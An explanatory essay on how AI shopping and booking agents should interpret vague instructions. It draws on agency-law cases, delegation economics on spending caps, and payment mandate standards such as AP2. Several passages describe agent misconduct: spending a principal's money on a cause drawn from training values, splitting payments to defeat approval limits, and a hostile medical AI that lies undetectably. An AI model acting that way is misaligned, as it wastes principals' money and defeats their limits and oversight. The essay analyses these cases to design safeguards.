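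Fiduciary duty rules out self-serving interpretations of an instruction. If two hotels fit the description "a good hotel" and one pays the agent a commission, the agent can't count the commission in that hotel's favor.

The agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands when it decides how to act. It doesn't lose that authority because something happens later that nobody could have expected. But it can't rely on an interpretation that was reasonable last week if it has since learned something that makes it unreasonable.

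The test gives a sensible result for each of the three reasons for silence. If the context suggests that the principal left a point open, the agent may choose. If she didn't foresee the point, the agent relies on its understanding of her objectives. If she thought the answer too obvious to state, a reasonable person in the agent's position would usually know it too.

*Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a commercial case decided in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) in 1921, illustrates how much an agent can commit its principal to when acting on a few words. A London merchant called Weiss had bought 90 tons of bristle fibre from a seller in Colombo, but the wartime shortage of cargo space delayed the shipment for months. Weiss cabled his representative, Gordon Bonas, "arrange fibre first". Bonas went to Colombo and promised the seller that Weiss would pay the extra cost of shipping by a roundabout route, which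 the seller put at £378.

The cable didn't mention extra shipping costs, but Bertram concluded that an instruction to arrange the shipment gave Bonas authority to make any reasonable arrangement. The size of the sum supports this conclusion, since £378 to get the fibre moving was not extravagant compared with the £900 that Weiss paid his own buyers after the deal collapsed. The collapse was partly due to Bonas going back on his promise.

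### "Buy no more horses"

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third), gives the example of an agent who buys animals for a menagerie and is told, "Buy no more horses." Although the principal has not been silent, the agent still has to decide what the prohibition covers and how long it lasts, and the test in section 2.02 applies to those questions as well.

Suppose the agent knows that the owner banned buying horses because the stables are full, and a dealer then offers six donkeys. Buying them would comply with the literal words, but donkeys need stalls too, so a reasonable person who knew the owner's reason wouldn't think she wanted them. The agent therefore can't justify the purchase by pointing to the wording. If she had banned horses because visitors were bored with them, the donkeys might be welcome.

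Suppose a fire kills half the horses the following week. The stables are no longer full, so the reason for the instruction is gone. Because the test applies when the agent acts, the agent may take the fire into account. But the fire only makes it doubtful that the owner still wants the ban. She may have decided to give up horses, or may need the money for repairs. If the agent can reach her, the reasonable course is to ask before buying. If she is at sea for a month and the menagerie has no horse left to pull the feed wagon, the case for buying one is much stronger.

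It is easier to judge a case where the agent deliberately departs from an instruction. The stables are still full and the agent knows the ban applies, but a champion racehorse is for sale at a quarter of its value. Even if the agent is right that the owner would make a fortune, it has no authority to buy, because it would be acting against what it knows the instruction means. The traveller's $3,080 package was a milder version of the same problem.

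The owner can still adopt the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but an agent who counts on this risks the owner's money. In the Ceylon case, Weiss first rejected a second contract, for coconut oil, as unauthorised. He then dealt with part of the oil as his own and accounted to the seller for it at the contract price, so the court treated him as having ratified the contract.

Sometimes a principal expressly gives an agent discretion, as when the menagerie owner says "Buy whatever animals you think best." The agent may then choose between a camel and a llama without guessing which she prefers. But she gave it that freedom so that it could stock her menagerie well, so it can't buy its brother's lame camel at twice the market price, just as Dworkin's sergeant can't use an order to pick "any five men" to get his house painted.

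### When an instruction has two meanings

Agents sometimes act in good faith on one meaning of an ambiguous instruction when the principal intended another. The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar at up to a certain price, and added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons at that price, and shipped it. Livingston refused it because he had wanted the whole order in one shipment. The agents had understood that they could send it in parts.

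The House of Lords found for the agents. If a principal gives an order that could have two meanings and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't reject the act on the ground that he meant the other. One argument for this rule is that the principal chose the words and could have made them clearer.

The Supreme Court of Colorado reached a similar result in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935). A lending association in Wyoming was making a $3,000 loan secured on a house in Colorado, and wanted its agent, Smith, to use part of the money to pay taxes on the property. It sent a cheque for $551.60 and wrote that this should pay the city improvement taxes in full and clear an overdue tax bill of $114.90. Smith had written more than once that he would pay the taxes due by the end of 1931, and the association had never corrected him. He paid only the instalments then due.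 The borrower later defaulted, and the association sued Smith for $427.62.

Bouck found the instructions ambiguous and Smith's interpretation reasonable, so the association had to bear the loss. He quoted the first Restatement of Agency, under which an agent isn't liable for a "reasonable but erroneous interpretation" of ambiguous orders.

The association probably meant Smith to pay everything in full. The opinion lists outstanding improvement taxes of $345.84 for paving and $90.86 for a storm sewer, which together with the overdue bill of $114.90 come to exactly $551.60. But the association had made a mistake about the overdue bill. Clearing it cost $421.72, because Smith also had to pay the next three years' taxes. The full total would have been $858.42, so the cheque and the letter could not both be right. Smith's interpretation was defensible, but it would have been better to point out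 the mismatch than to resolve it alone.

Both sides' letters mattered in this case because the association stayed silent after Smith had explained his plan. Silence at that point is much better evidence of consent than silence in the original instruction, because the principal has the question in front of her. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia applied the same idea to a document that could be read as letting agents make provisional contracts, which would stand unless their principals objected. If the principals did not object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed. An AI agent can create this kind of evidence by telling the traveller which fare it intends to buy, but her silence is weak evidence of consent if she was asleep when the message arrived.

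Later English judges have put more weight on the agent's duty to ask. In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the required documents), Lord Justice Robert Goff said that an agent can normally expect to act on its instructions without asking questions. But if the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, he thought it may well be right for the agent to ask for clarification if time permits, especially with modern communications.

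The UK Supreme Court quoted his comment with approval in Lord Leggatt's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). On this account, an agent that relies on its own interpretation must do so reasonably, not just honestly. In 1872, agents in Mauritius would have waited weeks for a reply from Liverpool. A booking agent can message the traveller in a second, so it has much less excuse for acting on an ambiguity it has noticed without asking.

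Noticing a problem with an instruction can be difficult, and even senior judges can disagree about when a mistake is obvious enough to require a question. Leggatt describes a 1926 case in which a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque, giving the correct payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have asked about the discrepancy. The House of Lords didn't question the bank's duty to take care, but decided that the bank hadn't broken it on those facts.

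The instruction in *Philipp* was clear. Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in two payments, and she confirmed each one when the bank phoned her beforehand. The court held that a bank with clear authority from its customer must generally pay promptly, and that whether the payment is wise is not the bank's concern. The duty of care applies only where the contract gives the bank some latitude, for example in choosing how to send the money. A shopping agent has far more latitude than a bank making a transfer, so many more of its decisions call for care.

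### Why unusual and very large acts need clearer words

A general instruction is weak evidence that the principal wanted something extraordinary. Many people who judged the amusement park trip compatible with "have fun" still doubted that an ordinary person would take the words to allow it. The more an act would surprise the principal or cost her, the more likely she is to have mentioned it if she wanted it.

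An agent with authority to make a purchase may still lack authority to accept an unusual term in the purchase agreement. In an example in Open Casebook, Paul hires Adam to buy first editions of gaming books. Adam has authority to sign a purchase agreement, since he can hardly buy the books without one. But the seller, Paul's enemy from school, slips in a clause that sends any claim over the bullying Paul once suffered to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. Adam has no authority to accept that clause, because a reasonable agent wouldn't think that a request for books included giving up the right to a trial over something unrelated.

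The textbook also gives an example based on *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.* (2018), in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. The court held that he lacked authority, even though he was a lawyer and the form was routine. Shopping agents will often meet such terms, because many websites require customers to tick a box before paying. Accepting the airline's ordinary conditions of carriage is incidental to buying the ticket, but accepting a paid membership that renews every year is not.

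Courts are stricter still with powers of attorney, the formal documents that authorise one person to act for another. In *Bryant, Powis and Bryant v. La Banque du Peuple* (1893), a company had given its agent written power to buy and sell goods and to charter ships. The agent borrowed money in the company's name, and the court held that the document did not allow it, although a trading business often needs to borrow. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law that many US states have adopted, lets an agent give away the principal's property or change a beneficiary designation only if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

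This strictness exists partly because lawyers usually draft powers of attorney with care, and because an agent may use one when the principal is too ill to supervise. A two-line message to a booking agent is much more casual, and reading it as strictly would defeat its purpose. Still, the concern about abuse applies to any agent with access to a large bank balance.

What counts as "large" also depends on the instruction. If the principal has mentioned $3,000, booking a $2,900 holiday isn't unusual, but signing her up for a free loyalty scheme that requires her to share her location for two years is.

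### Does the test work for software?

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), by a computer scientist and a law professor, compares the legal test with AI developers' methods. Both fields have to deal with incomplete instructions. Agency law uses implied authority, and AI research uses value alignment, which means building systems that act in accordance with human values even when their stated objective is incomplete.

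In one example, a principal tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a courier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal adds that the agent can spend up to $100 and the document must arrive by 10 a.m., the agent might find one service for $95 and another for $75. Choosing the more expensive one is probably reasonable if the cheaper one has been unreliable lately. Paying $150 is not reasonable, and the agent may have to cover the extra $50.

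Riedl and Desai argue that alignment training makes language models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request. This is plausible, because training rewards useful answers to short and imperfect questions, but they don't test it in an experiment. They also mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They think changing circumstances make such decisions hard. During a shortage caused by bird flu, for example, an agent has to weigh a high price against leaving the user without a staple food.

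The comparison is weakest on whose wishes count. Developers commonly train models on general values, to be helpful, honest and harmless, but implied authority depends on what one particular principal wants. An agent can therefore be well aligned in the general sense and still exceed its implied authority. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that must buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers of the same model. It buys from the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. The agent has stayed within the budget and arguably done some good, but it has spent the principal's money on a cause the principal didn't choose.

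Human agents also have a legal reason to stay within their authority, because they may have to pay for exceeding it. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty. A court or a customer can use the legal test to judge whether an agent's interpretation was reasonable, but the test does not by itself make the software interpret instructions reasonably.

The main question in section 2.02 is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. One can ask this about a program's position too, without deciding whether the program has a mind or can be a legal agent, but that position is hard to describe. A human assistant with the password to the traveller's email has not read 40,000 old messages and has no notice of what most of them contain. A program could search them all in a minute. If one of them is about her unapproved leave, it isn't clear whether the program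 has notice of that message before it searches.

Under a sensible standard, the program would check the sources directly relevant to the purchase, such as her calendar and previous bookings, but not everything it can open. Otherwise the test would reward agents for reading their principals' private correspondence before buying a plane ticket.

### Applying the test to the holiday

Most of the gaps in "a week in Lisbon for under $3,000" are easy to fill if the traveller has no relevant standing preferences.

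| What the agent must settle | Likely reason for her silence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar airlines to use | She left it open | Choose either |
| Whether to accept the airline's ordinary conditions | Too obvious to state | Accept them, since she can't fly otherwise |
| Whether to add $90 of travel insurance | She may not have thought of it | Suggest it, or buy it if she always has |
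| Whether to join a $15-a-month travel club for a discount | She didn't foresee it | Decline, because the commitment outlasts the trip |
| Whether to split a payment so that each part stays under an approval limit | Too obvious to state | Refuse, because this defeats the limit |

Whether to buy a refundable fare is harder to decide. Suppose the non-refundable trip costs $2,840 and the refundable one $2,930. Both are within her limit, and her instruction to book the holiday authorizes the agent to buy a ticket, so the choice depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand her objectives. If her calendar marks the week as "leave requested", that person would see that she may have to cancel and wouldn't buy the non-refundable fare without checking. If her last six tickets were all non-refundable and her leave is confirmed, the agent can reasonably buy the non-refundable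 fare and save her $90. If it finds no evidence either way, that fare may still be a reasonable choice, but the agent knows it is guessing about a purchase she can't reverse.

The test also resolves the case of the Lisbon flight on 3 May, when news of a strike pushed the fare below the traveller's $600 trigger. If the agent has seen the announcement, it can't reasonably think she wants it to buy the ticket before telling her about the strike. If it hasn't, and a reasonable agent watching only the price wouldn't have looked for strike news, it had authority to buy, and she owns the $520 ticket even though the strike may cancel the flight.

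## How much freedom to grant, and how spending limits express it

The legal test applies to an agent's interpretation after the agent has acted. A principal can also decide beforehand how many options to give the agent, usually by setting a spending cap. The payment or computing system enforces the cap however the agent interprets its instructions. For example, the principal could give the agent a prepaid card with $3,000 on it.

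Raising an agent's spending cap allows more purchases the principal would like, but also more that she wouldn't. Economists have calculated where to set the cap under simple assumptions, and their work shows what a principal needs to know about an agent before choosing one.

### The delegation problem

In the economic theory of delegation, the agent knows more than the principal about what a situation requires but wants something slightly different. For example, a branch manager knows what a new roof should cost but prefers expensive roofs. Head office can't pay the manager to choose differently and can only restrict the choices. If it allows a wide range, it benefits from the manager's knowledge but sometimes pays for a more expensive roof than the branch needs.

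Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), he proved that in the simplest case the best rule is an interval, which lets the agent choose anything between two limits. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano studied agents whose bias grows or shrinks with circumstances. They found that an interval is still best unless the bias changes very sharply, in which case the principal should permit only two choices. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) described the best set of choices for a much wider range of cases and showed that an interval is best when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough.

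This theory applies to software whose choices are consistently too high or too low, even if the software has no preferences in the human sense. An AI agent might overspend because its deployer earns a commission, or because the people who rated its answers during training liked premium products.

### A worked example

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent buy the data for its market reports. The right amount to spend on a report is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent learns the right amount by looking at what data sellers offer, which the firm has no time to do. But the agent aims to spend b more than the right amount. If b is $100 and the right amount is $400, the agent tries to spend $500.

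The firm's loss is the square of the error, so a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error, and spending too little is as bad as spending too much by the same amount. With money measured in units of $1,000, a $100 error is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01.

Under full freedom the agent overspends by b on every report, so the loss is always b².

The firm could instead ignore the agent's knowledge and spend $500 on every report, which is the best fixed amount because it is the average of what reports need. If θ is the right amount, the expected loss is

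∫₀¹ (θ − ½)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833.

The third option is a cap, c. The agent spends θ + b when that is below the cap and spends c otherwise, so the cap starts to matter when the right amount reaches c − b. Below that point the loss is b², as under full freedom. Above it, the error is the difference between the cap and the right amount. The expected loss is therefore

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

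which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As the cap rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore $1,000 minus b, which gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

This can also be shown without calculus. If b is $100, the cap is $900 and affects only reports that need more than $800. Those reports need $900 on average, so the cap is the amount the firm would choose for itself if it knew only that the agent had hit the limit. Ball and Gao give this as the general condition for the best cap when the agent already has the information.

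| Rule | Expected loss if the agent overspends by $100 | Expected loss if it overspends by $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| $500 on every report | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Best cap | 0.0087 (cap of $900) | 0.0540 (cap of $700) |

The square roots of these losses give the typical errors in dollars. With a bias of $100, the typical error is $100 under full freedom, $289 with a fixed spend and $93 with the best cap. The firm should clearly let the agent choose, and adding a cap reduces the error by only about $7.

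With a bias of $300, giving the agent full freedom is worse than fixing the spend at $500. A firm that compared only those two options would choose the fixed spend, but a cap of $700 is better than either, with a typical error of $232. Under this cap, the agent can spend as much as it wants only on reports that need less than $400. It still spends less on cheap reports than on expensive ones, which a fixed spend doesn't allow.

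If the bias reaches $500, the best cap is also $500. Without a cap, the agent would spend at least that much on any report, so with the cap it always spends exactly $500 and the firm gains nothing from the agent's knowledge.

Even the best cap sometimes blocks good purchases. A report that needs $1,000 of data gets $900 under one cap and $700 under the other. A manager who raises the cap every time it blocks a worthwhile purchase will therefore end up setting it too high, because nobody complains about the overspending that a lower cap would have prevented.

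### When the firm doesn't know the bias

In the example, the firm knows the agent's bias, and the bias is the same for every report. Neither is likely to be true of an AI agent, whose behaviour can change when its developer updates the underlying model.

Suppose the firm sets a cap of $900 because it expects a bias of $100, but the true bias is $300. Its expected loss is 0.0633, compared with 0.0540 under the right cap. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets a cap of $700 for an agent that overspends by only $100, its expected loss is 0.0153, which is worse than the 0.0100 it would lose with no cap.

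If the two biases are equally likely, the best single cap c is the one for which (1 − c)² equals the average of b². This gives $776, slightly below the $800 that would suit the average bias of $200, because large overspending does disproportionate harm. A firm might instead know only the maximum possible bias. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the firm also has no idea how often each situation will arise and wants to limit its worst possible loss, the best rule treats the bias as if it were at that maximum.

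An agent may also be biased toward spending too little. For example, a booking agent may always buy the cheapest fare, even for a traveller who may have to cancel. An agent that underspends by $100 never reaches a cap of $900, so the cap doesn't change its spending. This agent needs a minimum, and by the same calculation the best one is $100. Some agents may overspend on small jobs and underspend on large ones. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) covers biases that change direction like this, and finds that the best rule can include some randomness even at the amount where principal and agent agree.

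A bias that varies by task is easier to handle if the principal can tell the tasks apart. If an agent overspends by $20 on stationery and by $300 on software, a single cap will be wrong for at least one of the two. *Prior-Free Delegation* also shows that, under certain conditions, a principal who delegates several kinds of decision does best to restrict each kind separately. This supports setting limits by category, which OpenAI plans to do for its wallet.

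### When the firm doesn't know what tasks should cost

The case for a cap also depends on how often each amount is the right one. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which a different kind of rule works better than any cap. In terms of the market reports, suppose that half of them need $400 of data and half need $900, and that the agent, if unrestricted, would spend $100 too much on each. If the firm permits only $400 and $900, the agent chooses the nearest permitted amount, spending $400 instead of $500 or $900 instead of $1,000, which is what the firm wants in both cases. The best cap is $900, and under it the agent still overspends by $100 on the reports that need $400.

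A firm entering a new line of business may have no idea how often each amount will be right. He et al. look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in this situation. They find that a fixed cap offers no better guarantee than the better of two simpler rules, full freedom and no freedom. Under a cap of $900, for example, an agent with a bias of $100 still overspends by $100 on a report that needs $300, so the worst case is at least as bad as under full freedom. Any fixed rule has a worst-case loss of at least b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller, where b is the agent's bias. The firm can achieve that minimum by giving full freedom or none.

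Randomness can improve the guarantee. If the bias is $500, full freedom and a fixed spend of $500 both have a worst-case loss of 0.25. He and colleagues consider a rule that sets the spend at $250 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from $500 to $1,000. This reduces the worst-case loss to 0.1875, because the two parts of the rule have large losses on different reports.

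Their best rule always permits a default amount, about $408 in this example, and never permits anything between $408 and $592. Above $592, it sometimes permits a range of amounts with randomly drawn limits. The gap stops an agent with an upward bias from spending a bit more than the default on every report, so the agent exceeds the default only when a report needs considerably more. The researchers compare this to companies that keep investment at its usual level until a project passes a review and then commit far more money.

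Jia studies a firm that knows the right amount on average but nothing else about how it varies. If the bias is smaller than that average, a randomly drawn cap gives the firm a better guarantee than any fixed cap. Jia concedes that actual lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, and few people would want a payment card whose limit changed at random. Most principals also know more than those in these papers. A firm with two years of receipts knows roughly what its reports cost and can use them to set a cap, which is simpler than drawing one at random. A gap in the permitted amounts is easier to adopt than a random cap. For example, a firm could let its agent spend up to $400 without asking, require a written case for anything above $600, and allow nothing in between.

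### One decision or many

The worked example also treats each report as a separate decision. A limit on total spending can do much better than a cap on each report. Suppose the firm gives the agent $50,000 to divide as it likes among 100 reports, and the agent can see what all of them need before it buys anything. An agent with a bias of $100 would like to spend about $60,000. If, like the firm, it minds large errors more than small ones, it will cut every report by about the same amount. This removes nearly all the overspending and still gives expensive reports more than cheap ones. The expected loss per report falls to 1/1,200, or about 0.0008. That corresponds to a typical error of $29, compared with $93 under the best cap on each report.

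The reports arrive one at a time, so an agent that spends freely in January may have nothing left in December. But the firm can predict the total cost of 100 reports much more accurately than the cost of any one, so a total limit can be fairly tight without blocking many good purchases.

### Agents that don't look, are mistaken or are hostile

An AI agent doesn't start out knowing what a report needs, so it has to search. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the facts and would prefer to avoid it. They find that the principal can encourage the agent to look by forbidding the choice it would make in ignorance. If the market-data agent would spend about $600 without checking any sellers, the firm could rule out amounts near $600. This works on agents that weigh effort against results. With a software agent, the firm can more directly tell it to get three quotes and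 check that it did.

The agent may also share the principal's goals completely but be wrong about the facts. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to such an agent only if she "totally trusts" it. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she expects the same. If she learns that it expects her to rate a hotel at least 8 out of 10, for example, she must expect that too, and the same must hold for restaurants, flight delays and everything else. Hardly anyone trusts another person that far, let alone new software. The paper therefore develops weaker conditions for particular contexts, which would let a traveller delegate flights to an agent that is reliable about flights but not about restaurants.

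A hostile agent can do more harm. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine a medical AI system that may be working for or against its designer. A treatment would help 40% of patients. Each correct treatment scores 1 and each mistaken one scores −1, so with no further information the best policy is to treat nobody, for a score of 0. Suppose the designer lets the system use a trait that 40% of patients have. At best, the trait picks out exactly the patients who need treatment, and the score is 0.4. At worst, the system falsely reports that two-thirds of the patients without the trait need treatment. Nobody can detect the lie because it fits the known overall rate, so doctors treat all of these patients, though none needs it, for a score of −0.6.

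Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to restrict how many patients the system can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the system can single out only 1% of the population, it can cause at most 1% to be mistreated, though it can't do much good either. A spending cap likewise limits both the harm and the good an agent can do. The agent in the worked example overspends only by its bias, but a hostile agent could waste the whole $900 on every report. A principal who takes that possibility seriously should set the cap by what she can afford to lose.

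### How payment systems record a mandate

A mandate usually contains much more than a spending cap. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common format for recording what a user has authorised, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* addresses several questions, including how to verify that a user gave an agent authority for a particular purchase. AP2 uses a mandate for this, in a narrower sense than in earlier sections. The mandate here is a digital record, cryptographically signed so that any later change is detectable.

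In the first version of AP2, a user who wouldn't be present at the purchase gave the agent an "intent mandate". AP2's example is a mandate to buy a pair of shoes.

| Field | Value in the example | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" | No, the agent has to interpret it |
| Merchants | None named | Yes, if the user names some |
| Product codes | None listed | Yes, if the user lists some |
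| Must be refundable | Yes | Yes, against the seller's refund terms |
| Expiry | 3 p.m. UTC on 16 September 2025 | Yes |
| User must confirm the basket | No | Yes |

With confirmation switched off, the agent can buy without further approval once the conditions are met, according to Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a software package that implements the format. The seller's basket in AP2's example contains one item, "Cool Shoes Max", at $120. The basket lists no colour or size, so a program comparing the two records couldn't check whether the shoes were red or would fit.

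The example also has no field for a maximum price. The Legal Context Protocol's *AP2*, a guide to using the format alongside another standard, describes intent mandates as including spending caps. But in this example, a user who wanted a cap would have had to put it in the description, where only the agent would apply it.

The second version of AP2 has a clearer place for a budget. It divides the mandate into a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, the payment mandate contains the amount, the payment method and the timing. Each mandate starts "open", with conditions such as a budget, and becomes "closed" when it applies to a specific basket and price.

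One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent restates what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves. When tickets go on sale, the agent looks for some that meet the conditions, closes the mandate and buys them. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but it can check "near the main stage" only if someone has translated the phrase into a list of seating blocks. AP2 also lets a seller who is unsure of meeting the request bring the user back to confirm.

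AP2 is designed to provide proof of what the user intended, so that nobody has to rely on a language model's interpretation. The user's signature proves that she approved certain words and numbers, but if the words are vague, what she gets still depends on how the agent interprets them. For example, a signed record of "near the main stage" doesn't establish whether row 30 is near.

The card networks are building similar controls. Visa promised, when it launched its Intelligent Commerce programme in 2025, that cardholders could set spending limits and conditions for agents. Mastercard Agent Pay issues agents with payment tokens that work only within limits the customer has delegated, according to *SoK*, a survey of agent payments by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026). Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google to keep a tamper-resistant record of what a customer authorised.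 All of these are much better at enforcing an amount than a preference, because a card network usually sees the merchant and the total but not details such as the colour of the item.

The Legal Context Protocol deals with the seller's terms instead of the buyer's wishes. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private dispute-resolution service, launched it on 24 June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger and contributors including Google and IBM (*AAA and industry leaders launch legal protocol for agentic commerce*, 2026). The association argues in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that agents can already pay, but that there is no reliable legal record of what they agreed to or which country's law applies.

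Under the Legal Context Protocol, each seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. The file's one required field is, at the simplest level, a link to the seller's terms. According to the protocol's *Level 1*, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase has consented to them. An earlier draft, *The Solution*, also describes a hash, a short code computed from the terms that changes if anyone alters a word. A machine can use the hash to check that the terms are the ones the seller published, but the hash doesn't show whether the traveller would accept them. If the terms include an unusual arbitration clause, the agent may have no authority to agree to it, even if the protocol treats the purchase as consent.

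### Limits on computing power

A computing budget can have the same kinds of field. Providers can count tokens, machine hours, dollars and concurrent copies of an agent, and can stop the work when any of them reaches a limit. An instruction such as "Test the software thoroughly" stays in natural language, like "near the main stage".

A limit set in tokens doesn't cap spending in dollars if the agent can choose between models with different prices. If a firm limits its agent to ten million tokens a day on a model that costs $3 per million, the agent can spend $30 a day. If the agent switches to a model that costs $15 per million, the same limit allows it to spend $150. A limit in dollars avoids this, provided it covers everything the agent can start, including paid tools and other agents to which it passes work.

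The market report example fits computing less well, because stopping a calculation slightly early can waste all the money spent on it. A report with $900 of data instead of $1,000 is a little worse, but a calculation that needs $1,000 of machine time may produce nothing if it stops at $900. An agent should therefore save partial results as it works. The firm can also release the money in stages, for example $100 to try the calculation on a small sample and another $900 if the sample works, so that it loses only $100 if the sample fails.

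A spending cap can also settle a conflict between instructions without anyone noticing. Suppose a firm tells an agent to test every software change but limits it to $50 a day. At $2 per test, the agent can't test 30 changes in a day. If the limit is only an instruction, the agent may notice the conflict and raise it. If the computing system enforces the limit, testing stops after the 25th change, and the last five are released untested unless someone has set up a warning.

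### Where limits fail

Zhang and colleagues identify "misuse under valid authorization" as one of the main risks in agent payments. For example, an agent with a limit of $200 per purchase can spend $2,850 by making 15 purchases of $190, each of which passes the check. This can happen without any trickery, because an agent that buys airfare queries one at a time has no reason to treat the thousandth differently from the first.

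Stopping this requires a limit on the total or on the rate of spending. Zhang and colleagues class these separately from limits on single transactions because the system has to keep a record of what the agent has already spent. A shop that checks only its own sales can't enforce a total across ten shops, so the wallet or the card issuer has to do it. The check can also fail when requests arrive together. If $1,000 is left and two copies of an agent each ask to spend $700 at the same moment, a poorly designed system approves both before it records either. The system should set the money aside as soon as it approves the first request.

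Another failure occurs when the principal reduces the agent's authority. Suppose a firm authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on equipment, and the agent passes the job and a signed record of the limit to another company's agent. A week later the firm cuts the limit to $10,000. The second agent still has the old record and orders $18,000 of equipment. Checking the document alone would not reveal the problem, because the signature is genuine and the amount is below the signed limit.

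The payment system can prevent this by looking up the current limit before every payment, which requires a record that the firm can change and everyone else consults. How feasible this is depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms and the open internet. A firm that governs every agent can replace the old limit everywhere itself, but on shared platforms and the open internet it depends on other organisations to act on the change. An expiry date helps in every case. A mandate that lasts one day exposes the firm to an outdated limit for a day at most, though someone has to renew it every morning.

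Caps are least useful against purchases that are within budget but unwanted. In the worked example, the only possible mistake is spending the wrong amount. If a report needs $400 of data on Portugal and the agent spends $400 on data about Brazil, the example would show no loss, and neither a cap nor a running total would catch the error. A field that names the country would catch it, but the principal can't add a field for every way a purchase could be wrong.

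AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding back to the user, which can catch some of the rest, depending on what the agent writes. Repeating "two tickets near the main stage, up to $1,000" doesn't show the user how the agent interprets "near". But if the agent writes "two standing tickets in front of the stage, up to $1,000", a user with a bad knee will see the problem before the agent buys anything.

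## When the agent should stop and ask

Whether an agent should ask a question depends on how much better it could choose if it knew the answer, and on how much trouble the question causes the user. When an agent booking a holiday checks its understanding with the traveller, she has to read the message and reply. If it did this for the airline, the seat, the airport tax and the hotel pillows, she could book the holiday faster herself. But if it never asked, it would sooner or later buy a ticket she couldn't use.

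### What an answer is worth

Suppose a non-refundable flight to Lisbon costs $550 and a refundable one costs $700. If the traveller's dates change, the non-refundable ticket is worthless and she has to buy the $550 fare again, for a total of $1,100. She can move the refundable ticket to other dates for free, so she pays $700 either way. The agent estimates a 20% chance that her dates will change.

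If the agent chooses without asking, the non-refundable ticket will cost her on average

0.8 × $550 + 0.2 × $1,100 = $660.

This is less than $700, so the agent should buy it. If the agent asks first, and she knows whether her dates will change, it can buy the cheap ticket when they are firm and the refundable one when they aren't. The average cost is then

0.8 × $550 + 0.2 × $700 = $580.

The answer is therefore worth $660 − $580 = $80. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. If a is an act the agent could choose, s is a situation it might be in, p(s) is the probability of that situation and C(a, s) is what the act would cost in it, then

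value of the answer = minₐ Σₛ p(s) C(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ C(a, s).

The agent should ask if knowing the situation would reduce its average cost by more than the cost of asking. This reduction is the average cost of the best single act the agent can pick without knowing the situation, minus the average cost when it can pick the best act for each situation.

If the chance of a change is only 2%, the non-refundable ticket costs $561 on average. Getting the traveller's answer before buying would lower the average cost to $553, so the answer is worth $8. If she would pay up to $10 to avoid an interruption, the agent should ask her when the chance is 20% and buy the non-refundable ticket without asking when it is 2%.

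The answer is worth most, about $109, when the chance that her dates change is about 27%, because at that point the two tickets cost the same on average. Below 27%, the agent would otherwise buy the non-refundable ticket, and the value of the answer rises with the chance of a change. Above 27%, it would buy the refundable ticket anyway, and the value falls. The answer is worth $75 at 50%, when the agent is least sure about her dates, and only $15 at 90%.

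These figures assume that she knows the answer. If her manager hasn't decided about her leave, she may only be able to say "probably fine" or "it's touch and go". Suppose the two replies are equally likely, and mean a 10% and a 30% chance of a change. After the first reply the agent still buys the non-refundable ticket, at an average cost of $605. After the second it buys the refundable one for $700. The average across both replies is $652.50, so the question is worth $7.50 instead of $80. All of that value comes from the second reply, because a reply is worth something only if it changes the agent's choice.

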